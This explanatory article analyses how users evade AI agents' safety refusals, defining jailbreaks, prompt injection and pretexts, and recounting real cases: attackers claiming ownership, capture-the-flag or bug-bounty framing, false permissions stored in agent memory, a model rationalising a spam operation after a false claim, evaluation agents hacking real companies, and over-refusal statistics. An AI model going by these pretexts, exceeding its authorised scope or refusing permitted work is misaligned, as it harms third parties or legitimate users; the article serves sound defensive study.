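# Social engineering and prompt engineering as ways of evading AI agents' safety refusals

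## Refusals, agents and the terms used

Refusal evasion means presenting a task so that an AI model does something it would have refused to do if given the relevant facts. These models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or with breaking into a stranger's computer. People get past these limits by claiming permission they do not have, inventing a setting, or hiding what the work is for. The practice began with chatbots and matters more now that models also act as agents, which carry out tasks themselves.

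A refusal is a model's decision, for policy reasons, not to do all or part of what a user asks. A model that fails because it lacks the skill has not refused. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of how models word refusals, separates flat non-compliance ("I can't help with that") from replies that offer something else, such as general guidance, instead of doing the task. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer alternatives without answering. It counts the last two as refusals.

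Partial help is harder to classify. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, describes tests of OpenAI's flagship model on requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. An early version sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio pointed out that a user could still apply this help to the dangerous sequence.

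### Three places where a request can stop

A trained model can refuse a request, a separate classifier that reads inputs or outputs can block it, or the provider can act against the user's account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, lists the same three layers: trained refusals, safety classifiers, and offline detection and disruption.

Developers train a model to refuse after its main training on text. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer, which for a harmful request is a refusal. In a variant, another AI model compares the answers. Direct preference optimization skips the separate scoring step and adjusts the model directly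 on the preferred and rejected answers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added simulated agent tasks and training against jailbreaks, which according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) teach the model "not only to respond safely but also to act safely". All this training changes how likely the model is to refuse a given input but doesn't set a fixed rule, and Jones and colleagues call the result somewhat brittle. Training can still improve refusals a good deal. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

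A classifier here is a separate model that only sorts content into what the provider allows and what it does not. In OpenAI's system for Astra, a fast classifier scans conversations for biology and cybersecurity and passes what it flags to a slower reasoning model, which blocks high-risk responses. Other classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and can pause the answer midway for a further check. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can hand a flagged prompt to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it, and a message tells the user about the switch, according to *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the release. Anthropic reported that, as a result, Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests.

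Action against an account is slower, but it can be based on a pattern that isn't visible in any single conversation. OpenAI sends accounts that cross risk thresholds to deeper automated review, and some of them to human reviewers. It may then monitor an account more closely, restrict it, suspend it or ban it. It can also switch a high-risk account to a setting in which the model is trained to refuse a wider range of security work.

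A tester who sees only whether a request was blocked may be unable to tell which layer blocked it. In SecureBio's tests, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests about evading DNA screening when OpenAI had switched the biology classifiers off. With the production safeguards on, the system blocked every one. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them without the classifiers. With the safeguards on, a customer would have noticed no difference between the two versions, even though the early one relied almost entirely on the classifiers. Layers can also fail together. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that classifiers built on language models may share failures with the models they monitor. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from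 its classifiers for that reason.

### What changes when a model acts

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands), a browser or other software. The model produces only text. Surrounding software, often called a scaffold, runs the command or function call in that text and puts the result into the model's next prompt. Vassilev and colleagues define an agent by this loop. An agent asked why a web page loads slowly might open the page, time its parts, read the code, change a line and time it again, without a person choosing any of the steps. The scaffold is separate from the model, so the same scaffold can run different models. Jones and colleagues ran eight models from five companies in OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

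A chatbot produces text, which someone still has to use before it does harm. An agent can send an email or delete a file itself, and blocking its final message doesn't undo the action. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed jailbreaks of agents and tested a set of defences, found that a filter could clean up the final response while the planning, memory or tool use behind it remained unsafe. A test that checks only the final message will therefore miss failures. OpenAI scores its agent evaluations on both the model's actions and its final message.

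An agent's job also consists of steps, most of which look routine. Reading a configuration file or checking which software version a server runs can be part of ordinary maintenance or an intrusion. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps, across sessions, accounts and products, into a harmful whole. Deliberately dividing a harmful job this way is called task splitting. Legitimate jobs are also made up of such steps, so it is hard to tell from the steps alone whether a job is harmful.

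The largest change concerns legitimacy. Jones and colleagues contrast a request for a cake recipe with a request for a firebomb recipe, where the wording is enough to decide whether to refuse. The wording is not enough when the request is to test a website for weaknesses, because the same commands are routine paid work with the owner's consent and an attack without it. The decision depends on who owns the server and what the owner has agreed to, which are facts outside the conversation. An agent can investigate some of this by looking up where an address leads, examining the site's security certificate and reading the pages. Jones and colleagues argue that it should do so before deciding, but they concede that agents "cannot reliably verify legitimate authorization".

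| Question | What an agent can observe | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | The messages, and any account details the software passes on | Who is typing, and for whom that person works |
| What is the target? | Its address, certificate and page content | Whether its owner agreed to the work |
| Is there permission? | A letter or ticket that the user supplies | Whether the person named in it wrote it |
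| What is it for? | The stated purpose and the steps so far | What the user will do with the result |
| Is this the whole job? | The current session | What the user has asked for elsewhere |

Even the middle column needs care, because whoever controls the computer an agent runs on also controls much of what the agent can see from it. For example, an address that looks like a private test server may lead to somebody's live website, and a well-known address may lead to a harmless copy.

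### Jailbreak, prompt injection and social engineering

The terms for ways of misleading a model overlap, and an example helps to separate them. A company gives its staff an agent that can read email and query the customer database. The agent's rules allow it to export customer records only for approved people. A clerk without approval wants the records.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its own safety rules. The clerk attempts one by telling the agent to play a character who has no rules. Vassilev and colleagues list this kind of role-play among the known methods. If it works, the agent exports the records even though nothing it has read suggests that the clerk is allowed to have them.

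In a prompt injection, someone, often not the user, redirects a model by placing instructions in material it reads. Suppose now that the clerk is honest and asks the agent only to summarize the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. If the agent follows it, the company loses its data even though the clerk has deceived nobody.

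Social engineering, which is much older than AI, means getting someone to grant access or help by deceiving or pressuring them, without breaking a technical barrier. For example, a caller might talk a receptionist into giving out a password. The clerk does the same to the agent by falsely writing that the auditors need the records today and that the head of sales has approved. A made-up identity, purpose or setting like this is called a pretext. It leaves the agent's rule unchanged, and the agent applies that rule correctly to false facts. If the auditors were waiting and the head of sales had approved, the same message would be true and the export would be proper.

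Published papers use these terms more loosely. Vassilev and colleagues count as a jailbreak any attack by the user that aims to get around restrictions on a model's output, which would include the story about the auditors. They call the stranger's email an "indirect" prompt injection and keep "direct" for users whose own instructions compete with those of the application's designer. Mia and colleagues count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy, so an email that merely made the agent summarise the wrong messages would not qualify. Two papers that report jailbreak rates may therefore have counted different things. Refusal evasion, as defined at the outset, fits the auditors' story best. It fits the role-play less well, because the agent there is not missing any facts, and a separate test is needed to distinguish it from prompt engineering (wording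 and arranging input to get better results).

### Dual-use tasks and over-refusal

A dual-use task is useful to both defenders and attackers. Testing a website for weaknesses is the standard example in security, and biology has many others. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* notes that agents able to design proteins and plan experiments can speed up discoveries or enable harm. Developers cannot handle such tasks with a list of forbidden topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and other dual-use fields. Access programmes address the same problem by giving vetted users more latitude.

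Over-refusal is refusing a request that the policy allows. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* counts a refusal to translate or rephrase a harmful text as over-refusal if the task itself is benign. Jones and colleagues produced over-refusal in agents by serving harmless practice pages under the addresses of real websites. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task, some of them citing US computer-crime law, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but complaints about over-refusal continue. Classifiers also block benign requests. CyberScoop, a security news outlet, quoted Anthropic's admission about Fable 5 that "sometimes benign requests will trigger our classifiers", and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt long-running agent tasks with no obvious link to security.

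Greater caution often makes a model somewhat less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also wrongly refused more benign ones. On OpenAI's biology tests, Astra handled 99.8% of the most severe requests safely, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of benign requests it did not wrongly refuse fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. On OpenAI's broader safety tests, however, Astra both handled harmful requests more safely and wrongly refused fewer benign ones.

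### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Over-refusal also makes users' intentions harder to judge, because an honest person whom an agent has wrongly refused may reword the request and try again, just as a dishonest one would. How much a sign like this proves depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of cases in which a hypothesis is true, before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the evidence is if one hypothesis is true as it is if the other is true. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests to test a website come from people without permission, and that a warning sign appears in half of those but in only 5% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 10, but the sign appears in 50 requests from people without permission and 495 from people with it, so only about 9% of the requests that show the sign come from people without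 permission. A sign equally common in both groups has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

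## Evading a refusal and ordinary prompt engineering

People who want to get past a refusal use much the same techniques that developers recommend to honest users. The clerk's story about the auditors, for example, gives the agent context and a reason for the request. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's guide to its current models, recommends giving the model a role, explaining the reason for an instruction and setting out a job as numbered steps. Anthropic compares the model to a brilliant new employee who doesn't yet know how the company works. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to state what they want, who it is for and why it matters, and then to experiment.

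| Technique | Ordinary use | Use in evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a role | Getting answers suited to a Python programmer | Casting the model as a character without rules |
| Adding context | Explaining that speech software will read the answer aloud | Claiming an approval that nobody gave |
| Breaking up the work | Checking each stage before starting the next | Keeping any one request from showing the whole job |
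| Rewording after a failure | Clearing up a misunderstanding | Trying new versions until one gets through |

Ordinary prompt engineering has also been used to avoid refusals. Claude used to accept a prefill, in which the customer writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Customers used prefills to fix an output format, to skip an introduction and, according to Anthropic's guide, "to steer around unnecessary refusals". The AI security company HiddenLayer catalogues adversarial prompts in its APE taxonomy. *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy* (Lu, 2026) lists a closely related attack technique, in which the prompt seeds the model's answer with words the attacker prefers. Anthropic stopped accepting prefills for the final answer with its Claude 4.6 models, because newer models follow instructions well enough without them. It now recommends clear prompting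 to customers who meet unnecessary refusals.

Four features might separate evasion from ordinary prompting: the technique, the user's intent, the truth of what the user says, and whether the result breaks the policy.

### The technique used

A filter or a human reviewer can see the technique used in a prompt, but an attacker's intent, as Lu writes, is "not directly observable unless the attacker tells us". Some techniques have few innocent uses. Saban's *A Standardization Guide to Prompt Injection* describes replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which leaves a word readable to a person but can hide it from a filter. But innocent text can resemble such techniques. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for an older model, warned that encoded data and the long codes that identify versions of a program could set off the filters.

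Splitting a job causes more trouble for this criterion. A security team testing its own company's website might use one session to list the site's software, another to look up known flaws in it, and others to test those flaws. Anthropic's earlier guide *Chain complex prompts for stronger performance* recommended dividing complex work because each part then gets the model's full attention. Anthropic still recommends this to customers who want to inspect intermediate results, although newer models handle most multistep reasoning without it. An intruder could send the same requests in the same order so that no session reveals the whole job. A definition based on technique would put the intruder and the security team in the same class.

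An earlier version of HiddenLayer's taxonomy listed zero-shot prompting, which means asking a model for something without giving worked examples of the answer. Most of what people type into a chatbot fits that description. HiddenLayer removed zero-shot prompting as a separate technique in the June 2026 revision because it was "too broad and overlapped with ordinary prompting".

The same revision added pretexting, but a reader can't tell from a prompt alone whether its scenario is fabricated. If the head of sales really has approved an export, saying so in the prompt is useful context rather than a pretext. The taxonomy was built around observable techniques, but it still needed a fact from outside the text to describe social engineering.

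Technique can't define evasion, but it is still useful evidence of it, despite the removal of one entry. HiddenLayer kept entries that few honest users would need, such as prompts that imitate a policy file. A technique that evaders use much more often than other people has a high likelihood ratio and justifies a closer look. Zero-shot prompting has a ratio close to 1 because nearly everyone uses it.

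### The user's intent

Intent distinguishes the security team from the intruder. Saban, who uses "prompt injection" broadly enough to include jailbreaks, calls techniques "intent-agnostic" and defines the attack as a technique combined with malicious intent. Intent also matters when a provider decides what to do about an account, because the provider would want to ban the intruder and keep the security team as a customer.

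However, a user can have malicious intent without evading a refusal. Suppose a man who plans to break into a company's network asks a model how a certain kind of malware survives a restart, and the model answers as it would answer a student. The man has misused the model, but he met no refusal and did nothing to avoid one. If he had written his question as numbered steps to get a clearer answer, he would have combined malice with a technique and so met Saban's definition, even though the numbering would not have affected whether the model answered.

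People also evade refusals without malice. A teenager might falsely claim to work at a chemical plant to see whether a model will explain something restricted, and then do nothing with the answer. A poisoner could get past the refusal in the same way, so the developer still has a weakness to fix.

The teenager and the poisoner shared a narrower intent, to prevent a refusal, which the man who asked about malware did not have. Lu's revision makes a similar distinction. HiddenLayer's old list of attackers' objectives included getting past filters, which Lu now regards as a step attackers usually take toward another goal. The intent to prevent a refusal seems more useful for a definition because it concerns how the user presents the task, whatever the user wants it for.

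### The truth of what the user says

A pretext depends on a falsehood, so testing whether a claim is true identifies the clerk's story about the auditors as evasion. The test also gives a sensible result for penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester who truthfully tells an agent that a website's owner has signed a contract for the work has deceived nobody, even though the agent can't check the claim and an intruder could type the same sentence.

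However, much ordinary prompting is literally false without being meant to mislead, as when a user tells a model that it is a tax lawyer or a ship's captain. The clerk who asks the agent to play a character without rules isn't trying to mislead it either, but that request is a jailbreak. A user can therefore get past a refusal without making any false claim about the facts.

True statements can also serve a harmful plan. Suppose the tester's contract covers one online shop. The tester mentions the contract and then gives the agent the address of a rival shop, whose owner has not agreed to any testing. Each statement is accurate, but the agent wrongly concludes that the contract covers the rival shop. The tester's request would fail a requirement that statements be complete as well as true, because it leaves out the fact that the contract doesn't cover this shop.

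No user can tell a model everything, so completeness has to mean stating the facts relevant to the decision. The working definition of refusal evasion relies on the same idea, but it gives the wrong answer when a true statement makes the model more likely to refuse an honest user. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting statements of authority from defenders' requests cut refusals from 21.8% to 13.7% on the same tasks. A defender who knows this might not mention that she is authorised to do the work. If the model then helps her, it may well be doing something it would have refused had she mentioned it, so she would count as an evader under the working definition, even though her authorisation should have counted in her favour. The error comes from judging her request by how the model tends to behave, when it should be judged by the model's policy.

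### Whether the result breaks the policy

If only the result counts, the defender has done nothing wrong, because the policy allows defensive work. Lu takes this approach to prohibited content. HiddenLayer's taxonomy names the kind of output a prompt is meant to produce, and the system's policy determines whether that output is a violation.

The result also makes sense for capability evaluators, who often present an attack as an exercise because a refusal would hide what a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to hack their way through a simulated environment, within set rules, to find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. According to OpenAI, the instructions for an evaluation that began on 25 July 2026 told agents to act as cybersecurity experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, a common form of hacking competition. The agents had to break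 into three connected simulated environments, and the prompt listed the networks they could attack.

An intruder might describe a real target in words similar to an evaluator's, but the evaluator has permission. A developer sets its model's policy and can relax it for an evaluator, so an evaluator with the developer's consent doesn't break the policy even if the task description is partly untrue. A researcher who uses the same description without consent does evade the refusal, even if the findings are useful.

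The developer can't consent on behalf of the people whose computers an agent reaches. In these tests, AISI gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation, and found that some agents had directed "sustained, potentially harmful activity" at real people and organisations. When an agent acts against targets like these, it is false to describe the task as an exercise, whatever the evaluator intended.

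Evaluators sometimes make a task look worse than it is. Jones and colleagues showed agents the same practice server in two ways. At a local address, which looks like a private test machine, they measured proficiency *P*, the share of 20 challenges in which the agent found the weakness. At the address of a live website, they measured the refusal rate *R* on the same number of challenges. They then calculated a utility score:

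*U* = *P* × (1 − *R*)

An agent that finds 18 of the 20 weaknesses but refuses 16 of the 20 challenges scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Without the separate measurement at the local address, the evaluators couldn't tell whether such a low score came from caution or lack of skill. The live address deceived the agents, but it was the opposite of evasion because it gave them more reason to refuse.

*Same Request, Different Outcome*, from the security company Irregular, takes the focus on results further by proposing that refusal policies depend on the technical content of a request and ignore the user's stated intent. Irregular's researchers compared two prompts that asked for identical actions, including extracting secrets and deleting audit logs. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other because the stated intent differed. Security experts, who ignored the stated intent, judged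 that complying would carry out core steps in stealing credentials and have limited defensive benefit. They also expected few legitimate users to make such a request. A pretext would make no difference under a policy that considered only judgements of this kind.

However, such a policy would have to treat an authorised penetration test and an intrusion alike whenever the commands were the same. Irregular also concedes that its framework assesses each prompt in isolation and so may miss a harmful job that an attacker has split across several prompts. A session that only lists a website's software breaks no policy by itself, so catching the intruder requires judging the result of the whole job.

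Even then, a user or a model can break the policy without anyone evading a refusal. The man who asked about malware may use the answer in a break-in, which the policy forbids, but no trick in his question caused the model's failure. Models also break their policies by mistake while working for honest users.

The case of the tester with a genuine contract is different, because a policy can require proof of permission as well as permission itself. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* describes a verification programme for people whose authorised penetration tests Claude blocks. If a policy allows attacks on any system whose owner has agreed, the tester's work is allowed whether or not the agent can check the contract. If the policy allows such work only for verified users, an unverified tester who disguises the request is evading a refusal, even though the owner has consented and nobody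 is harmed.

### An amended definition

None of the four criteria works alone, but parts of them can be combined into a definition. Refusal evasion is presenting a task in a way intended to prevent a refusal, so that a model does something its policy forbids given the true facts. It counts as evasion only if the model would have refused had the user put the task plainly, by describing the whole job and stating the facts on which the policy depends. A block by a classifier counts as a refusal.

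The reference to policy excludes the defender, who obtains only what the policy allows. The comparison with a plain request includes role-play, where the model has all the facts but would have refused without the invented character. It also excludes a user who lies to get something the model would have provided anyway. That user attempted evasion, but there was no refusal to evade. Requiring an intent to prevent a refusal excludes honest mistakes, such as when a clerk unknowingly passes on a forged approval.

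| Case | Does the policy forbid the task on the true facts? | Did the user aim to prevent a refusal? | Is it evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defender deletes a true statement of authority | No | Yes | No |
| An evaluator with the developer's consent calls a task a competition | No | Yes | No |
| A tester openly cites a genuine contract | Only if it requires verification | No | No |
| A malicious user makes a plain request and the model accepts it | Yes | No | No |
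| A tester cites a true contract to attack a different target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A security team splits a job for quality | No | No | No |
| An intruder splits the same job for concealment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The malicious user is the hardest to classify. The model would probably have refused if he had stated his plan, so his silence might make him an evader under the original definition. But most people ask questions without explaining why. If silence alone counted, every undisclosed misuse would be evasion, and the term would no longer describe how people present tasks. He would be evading by omission if he had considered giving his reason and left it out to avoid a refusal, though the wording of the request could be the same either way.

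This is a drawback of the amended definition, since an outsider often can't tell what a user was aiming at. It matters less for testing models, because a tester can submit the same forbidden task plainly and in disguise, then count how often only the disguised version succeeds. But someone judging a user's conduct needs evidence of the aim, such as a series of attempts in which the user's account of the facts keeps changing.

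### Rewording after a mistaken refusal

The definition still leaves room for dispute about users who reword a request after a refusal that they believe was a mistake.

On one view, rewording a refused request is not evasion if the policy allows the task, because the user gains nothing that the developer meant to withhold. Anthropic itself advised Sonnet 4.5 users with a blocked message to rephrase it or add context about their legitimate purpose. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* similarly advises users of newer models that editing the previous message before retrying "often helps". The safeguards on these models check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block. It would be odd to call a user an evader for removing that text and trying again.

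On the other view, the user can't judge whether the refusal was a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin, within which the classifier blocks content that is "very likely benign". The developer may therefore have intended a refusal even when the user meant no harm. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Harmless and dangerous research are hard to tell apart in biology. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

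A user who keeps rewording a request until it gets through also resembles an attacker, because both are searching for the limits of what the classifier allows. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, in order "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It charges for blocks related to biology, frontier AI development and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), where it reports its lowest rates of false alarms. Requests blocked at that stage for other reasons, including cybersecurity, are free. Users are allowed to edit and retry, but a long series of failed attempts is expensive in some fields.

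The better answer depends on what the new wording does. Suppose a parent's question about a child's blood test is blocked, and the parent then truthfully explains that the numbers come from a doctor's letter. The explanation gives the system a more accurate picture of a harmless request. A biologist who disguises the name of a virus so that the classifier no longer recognises the subject makes the picture less accurate. The parent isn't evading a refusal, but the biologist is, because Anthropic withholds Fable's help with virology from general users even when their purpose is good. The defender who deletes a true statement of authority is closer to the parent. She gives the model less information but doesn't hide the task, which the policy allows.

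Whether refusing the same request is a mistake can also change over time. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to let through more everyday health questions, including those about lab results. In its tests, this cut biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85%. Before the update, a block on the parent's question would have been a side effect that Anthropic had knowingly accepted. Afterwards it would more likely have been an error. The parent was equally honest in both periods, but an attacker can also invent a doctor's letter, and a classifier that sees only the text can't tell the attacker from the parent. A developer therefore has good reason to limit retries for everyone, including honest users who aren't trying to evade anything.

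## False claims about identity, purpose and permission

A pretext, such as an invented doctor's letter, can misstate up to four things: who is asking, what the work is for, who has allowed it, and whether the setting is real. Each misstatement targets a different assumption that may affect whether a model helps.

| What the user misstates | What the model comes to believe | Example |
|---|---|---|
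| Who is asking | The user's role entitles them to the help | A clerk claims to be an auditor |
| What the work is for | The result will serve a harmless purpose | A thief describes a hunt for passwords as research |
| Who has allowed it | The person whose consent matters has given it | An intruder claims to own the server |
| Whether the setting is real | The work affects nobody outside an exercise | An intruder presents a live website as a competition target |

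A short claim can cover several of these. Someone who says they own a server claims both an identity and permission, since owners need nobody else's consent to test their own machines. A user who mentions a bug bounty, a reward that organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws, gives a purpose and implies permission. In the GTG-1002 spying campaign, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms. Even when one part of a claim is true, the others may not be, as with the tester whose genuine contract didn't cover the rival shop.

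An agent's belief about its setting can determine what it does even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* recounts one of them. For most of the run, an internal research model treated the real computers it reached as part of a capture-the-flag exercise, and it broke into a company's application, believing this was harmless. It then noticed that the computer belonged to a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. An attacker who tells an agent that a live target is part of a competition is trying to create the same false belief.

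### Logs that attackers left behind

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, described a large collection of prompt logs from people who used AI for hacking and fraud. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini log the user's prompts on the computer running the tool. The attackers had exposed these logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The logs therefore come from real attempts at misuse, not laboratory tests.

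Claims of ownership were among the most common methods, and models often accepted them without checking further. Many users also succeeded by calling their work a capture-the-flag competition or a bug bounty, and some stored a standing permission in the agent's memory. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks. Some attackers split up their jobs or, like the operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus, described them in neutral words, but those methods don't require a false statement.

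One Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly described the work as a capture-the-flag competition. The targets appeared to be live AI and streaming services, including platforms that carry surveillance camera video. Over two very long sessions, the agent used its tools more than 4,200 times. It found recordings that were accessible without an account, some of them almost a day long, and built software to play and save them. The agent had plenty of evidence that these were real services, but the competition claim apparently kept working.

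A Brazilian Portuguese-speaking operator got less consistent results. In some of the 64 sessions, the operator briefly claimed to own the site or server, and attempts to guess passwords and get around the site's defences followed. In others, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and refused to build a fake personnel form for stealing passwords. Cisco Talos found some signs that the operator was a genuine consultant, including a report in the name of a security company. But the operator acknowledged that one address didn't belong to the target, and password attacks on that address appear later in the logs. Even if the consultancy was real, it probably didn't have permission to attack it.

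### The bulk-mail case

The clearest example of a single claim changing a model's judgement comes from five sessions about an email operation. The operator wanted to know which of tens of millions of old email addresses still worked. Companies normally use a validation service for this, but the operator's system sent a real message to each address and took delivery as proof that somebody still had the mailbox. The message announced a change to the privacy policy of a website called Tubely. It contained an invisible image that reported when the recipient opened the message and from what internet address. Addresses that accepted the message became more valuable for later campaigns.

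The AI was the project's main developer. The operator often gave it only a goal, and the AI inspected the server, chose a method, made the changes and tested them. Much of the system worked badly, but it sent mail. Gmail eventually began limiting the messages because they kept failing a check on the sender's identity.

When the operator asked whether the project was legal, the model correctly distinguished a company cleaning its own subscriber list from one mailing people on unrelated lists. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent" and pointed out that the people on one list, which held 20 million records labelled as BigBasket shoppers, had never signed up to Tubely. A subject line about an account update would imply a relationship that might not exist.

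The operator disputed this on legal grounds. The model conceded the general point but kept its main objection, noting that CAN-SPAM, the US law on commercial email, still prohibits deceptive headers. The operator then claimed that Tubely had once had about 50 million people, which would make the addresses a recovered list of its own users.

The model accepted the claim without asking for evidence and reversed its assessment. It described the recipients as Tubely users and the subject lines as completely accurate, and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates". It also suggested that the other companies' names on the lists were only labels an internal team had given to batches of exported data. The operator had never offered this explanation, and had elsewhere described the lists as separate audiences from other sources.

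The claim had some basis in fact, since Cisco Talos traced Tubely to a social site that operated around 2009 to 2011 and linked it to the same operator. But people who encountered the site at the time complained that it asked new members for their email passwords and then sent invitations to everyone in their address books. Many of its contacts had therefore never agreed to anything. Even if there had been a genuine list of 50 million members, that wouldn't have shown that the BigBasket shoppers were on it.

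The project already contained enough evidence to doubt this claim, and the model had just used some of it to reach the right answer. It could have treated a grocery company's name on a list of Tubely users as a reason for doubt. Instead, it produced an explanation that made the evidence fit the claim.

The model had objected to the project in this exchange, but Cisco Talos doesn't report that it had refused to continue. It might have carried on even if the operator had said nothing about old users. The case is therefore better evidence of how a false claim can overcome a model's objection than a refusal.

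### When models asked for proof

Other models in the same collection were harder to persuade. One user, who seemed to be either new to security research or malicious, asked a model to test a company's systems. The model replied that doing so without authorisation would break US computer-crime law, and asked for the web address of a bug-bounty programme or a written statement of the permitted scope. In another session, the model agreed to confirm flaws by reading data but refused to change or delete anything on the live system "regardless of bug bounty context". The second answer is stronger in one respect, because its limit would hold even if the user was lying.

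Even here, the user sometimes only had to repeat that the work was for a bug bounty before the model continued. When a man was building tools to overwhelm websites with traffic, the model resisted more and more firmly, but only after it had supplied the basic software.

A hacker who broke into several Mexican government agencies told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, according to research by the security company Gambit that Claims Journal (2026) reported. Claude objected when the hacker's rules for the supposed test included deleting logs and hiding the command history. It replied that honest bug hunters need to document their actions for their reports.

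The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed written plan, which got past its safeguards. Gambit reported that Claude went on to run thousands of commands on government networks, and that the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data in about a month. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had entered its systems. Anthropic confirmed that the hacker kept probing until Claude complied, and said that Claude still refused some requests during the campaign.

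In both the Mexican and the bulk-mail cases, the model flagged a contradiction between the user's story and the work, but its later actions didn't reflect the objection. Someone reading the logs afterwards could use the same contradiction as evidence of dishonesty. Honest bug hunters have little reason to delete their logs, so a request to delete them should be much stronger evidence of dishonesty than the words "bug bounty", which honest and dishonest users both type.

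### Permission stored in memory

Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. A user might use it to record a project's programming language or how to run its tests. Some agents also save notes about the user between sessions. The scaffold puts this text into the model's prompt, so anything the user has written about permission is there before the first request.

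Cisco Talos found a Russian-speaking fraudster who had stored false claims in an AI agent's memory, where they applied to every later session. The fraudster claimed to be a penetration tester whose targets were all approved in advance, and instructed the model not to question the user's intentions. The fraudster then had the agent build a chatbot for cheating people out of cryptocurrency.

The method is at least a year older than this study. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The instruction file contained detailed methods of attack and a cover story about testing networks under official support contracts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that people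 running covert influence campaigns increasingly kept their instructions in persistent files, and reused some of them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

Honest researchers keep such files too. One workspace in the Cisco Talos collection belonged to someone who appeared to be taking part in a private bug-bounty programme. Its instruction file listed which systems the researcher could test, which were off limits and which kinds of flaw the programme excluded. The agent helped without objection and recorded more than 40 findings. Unlike the fraudster's file, which approved everything, this one mostly set limits. A reviewer could give some weight to that difference, although an attacker could copy the format of a real programme's rules.

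In coding agents, "permission" can also mean the user's approval to run a command, and this second meaning can make the problem worse. These agents often ask before running a command, and users can approve whole classes of command in advance to avoid the interruptions. A French-speaking operator who was harvesting passwords and keys from websites had approved 121 command patterns. Users are entitled to give this approval because it covers what the agent may do without asking them again. It doesn't authorize an attack, because only the target's owner can consent to one.

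### Limits of the logs

Cisco Talos concluded that the models' safeguards gave little protection. The logs it collected show that simple false claims can succeed against several different products, but not how often they succeed, because the researchers published neither the total number of attempts nor a success rate.

The logs also come from attackers who left their records exposed and who are probably more careless than average. Careful attackers may use methods that this collection missed, so the absence of sophisticated encoding may not hold for attackers in general. People whom a model refused at once may also have left shorter records, or moved to another model and left none, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

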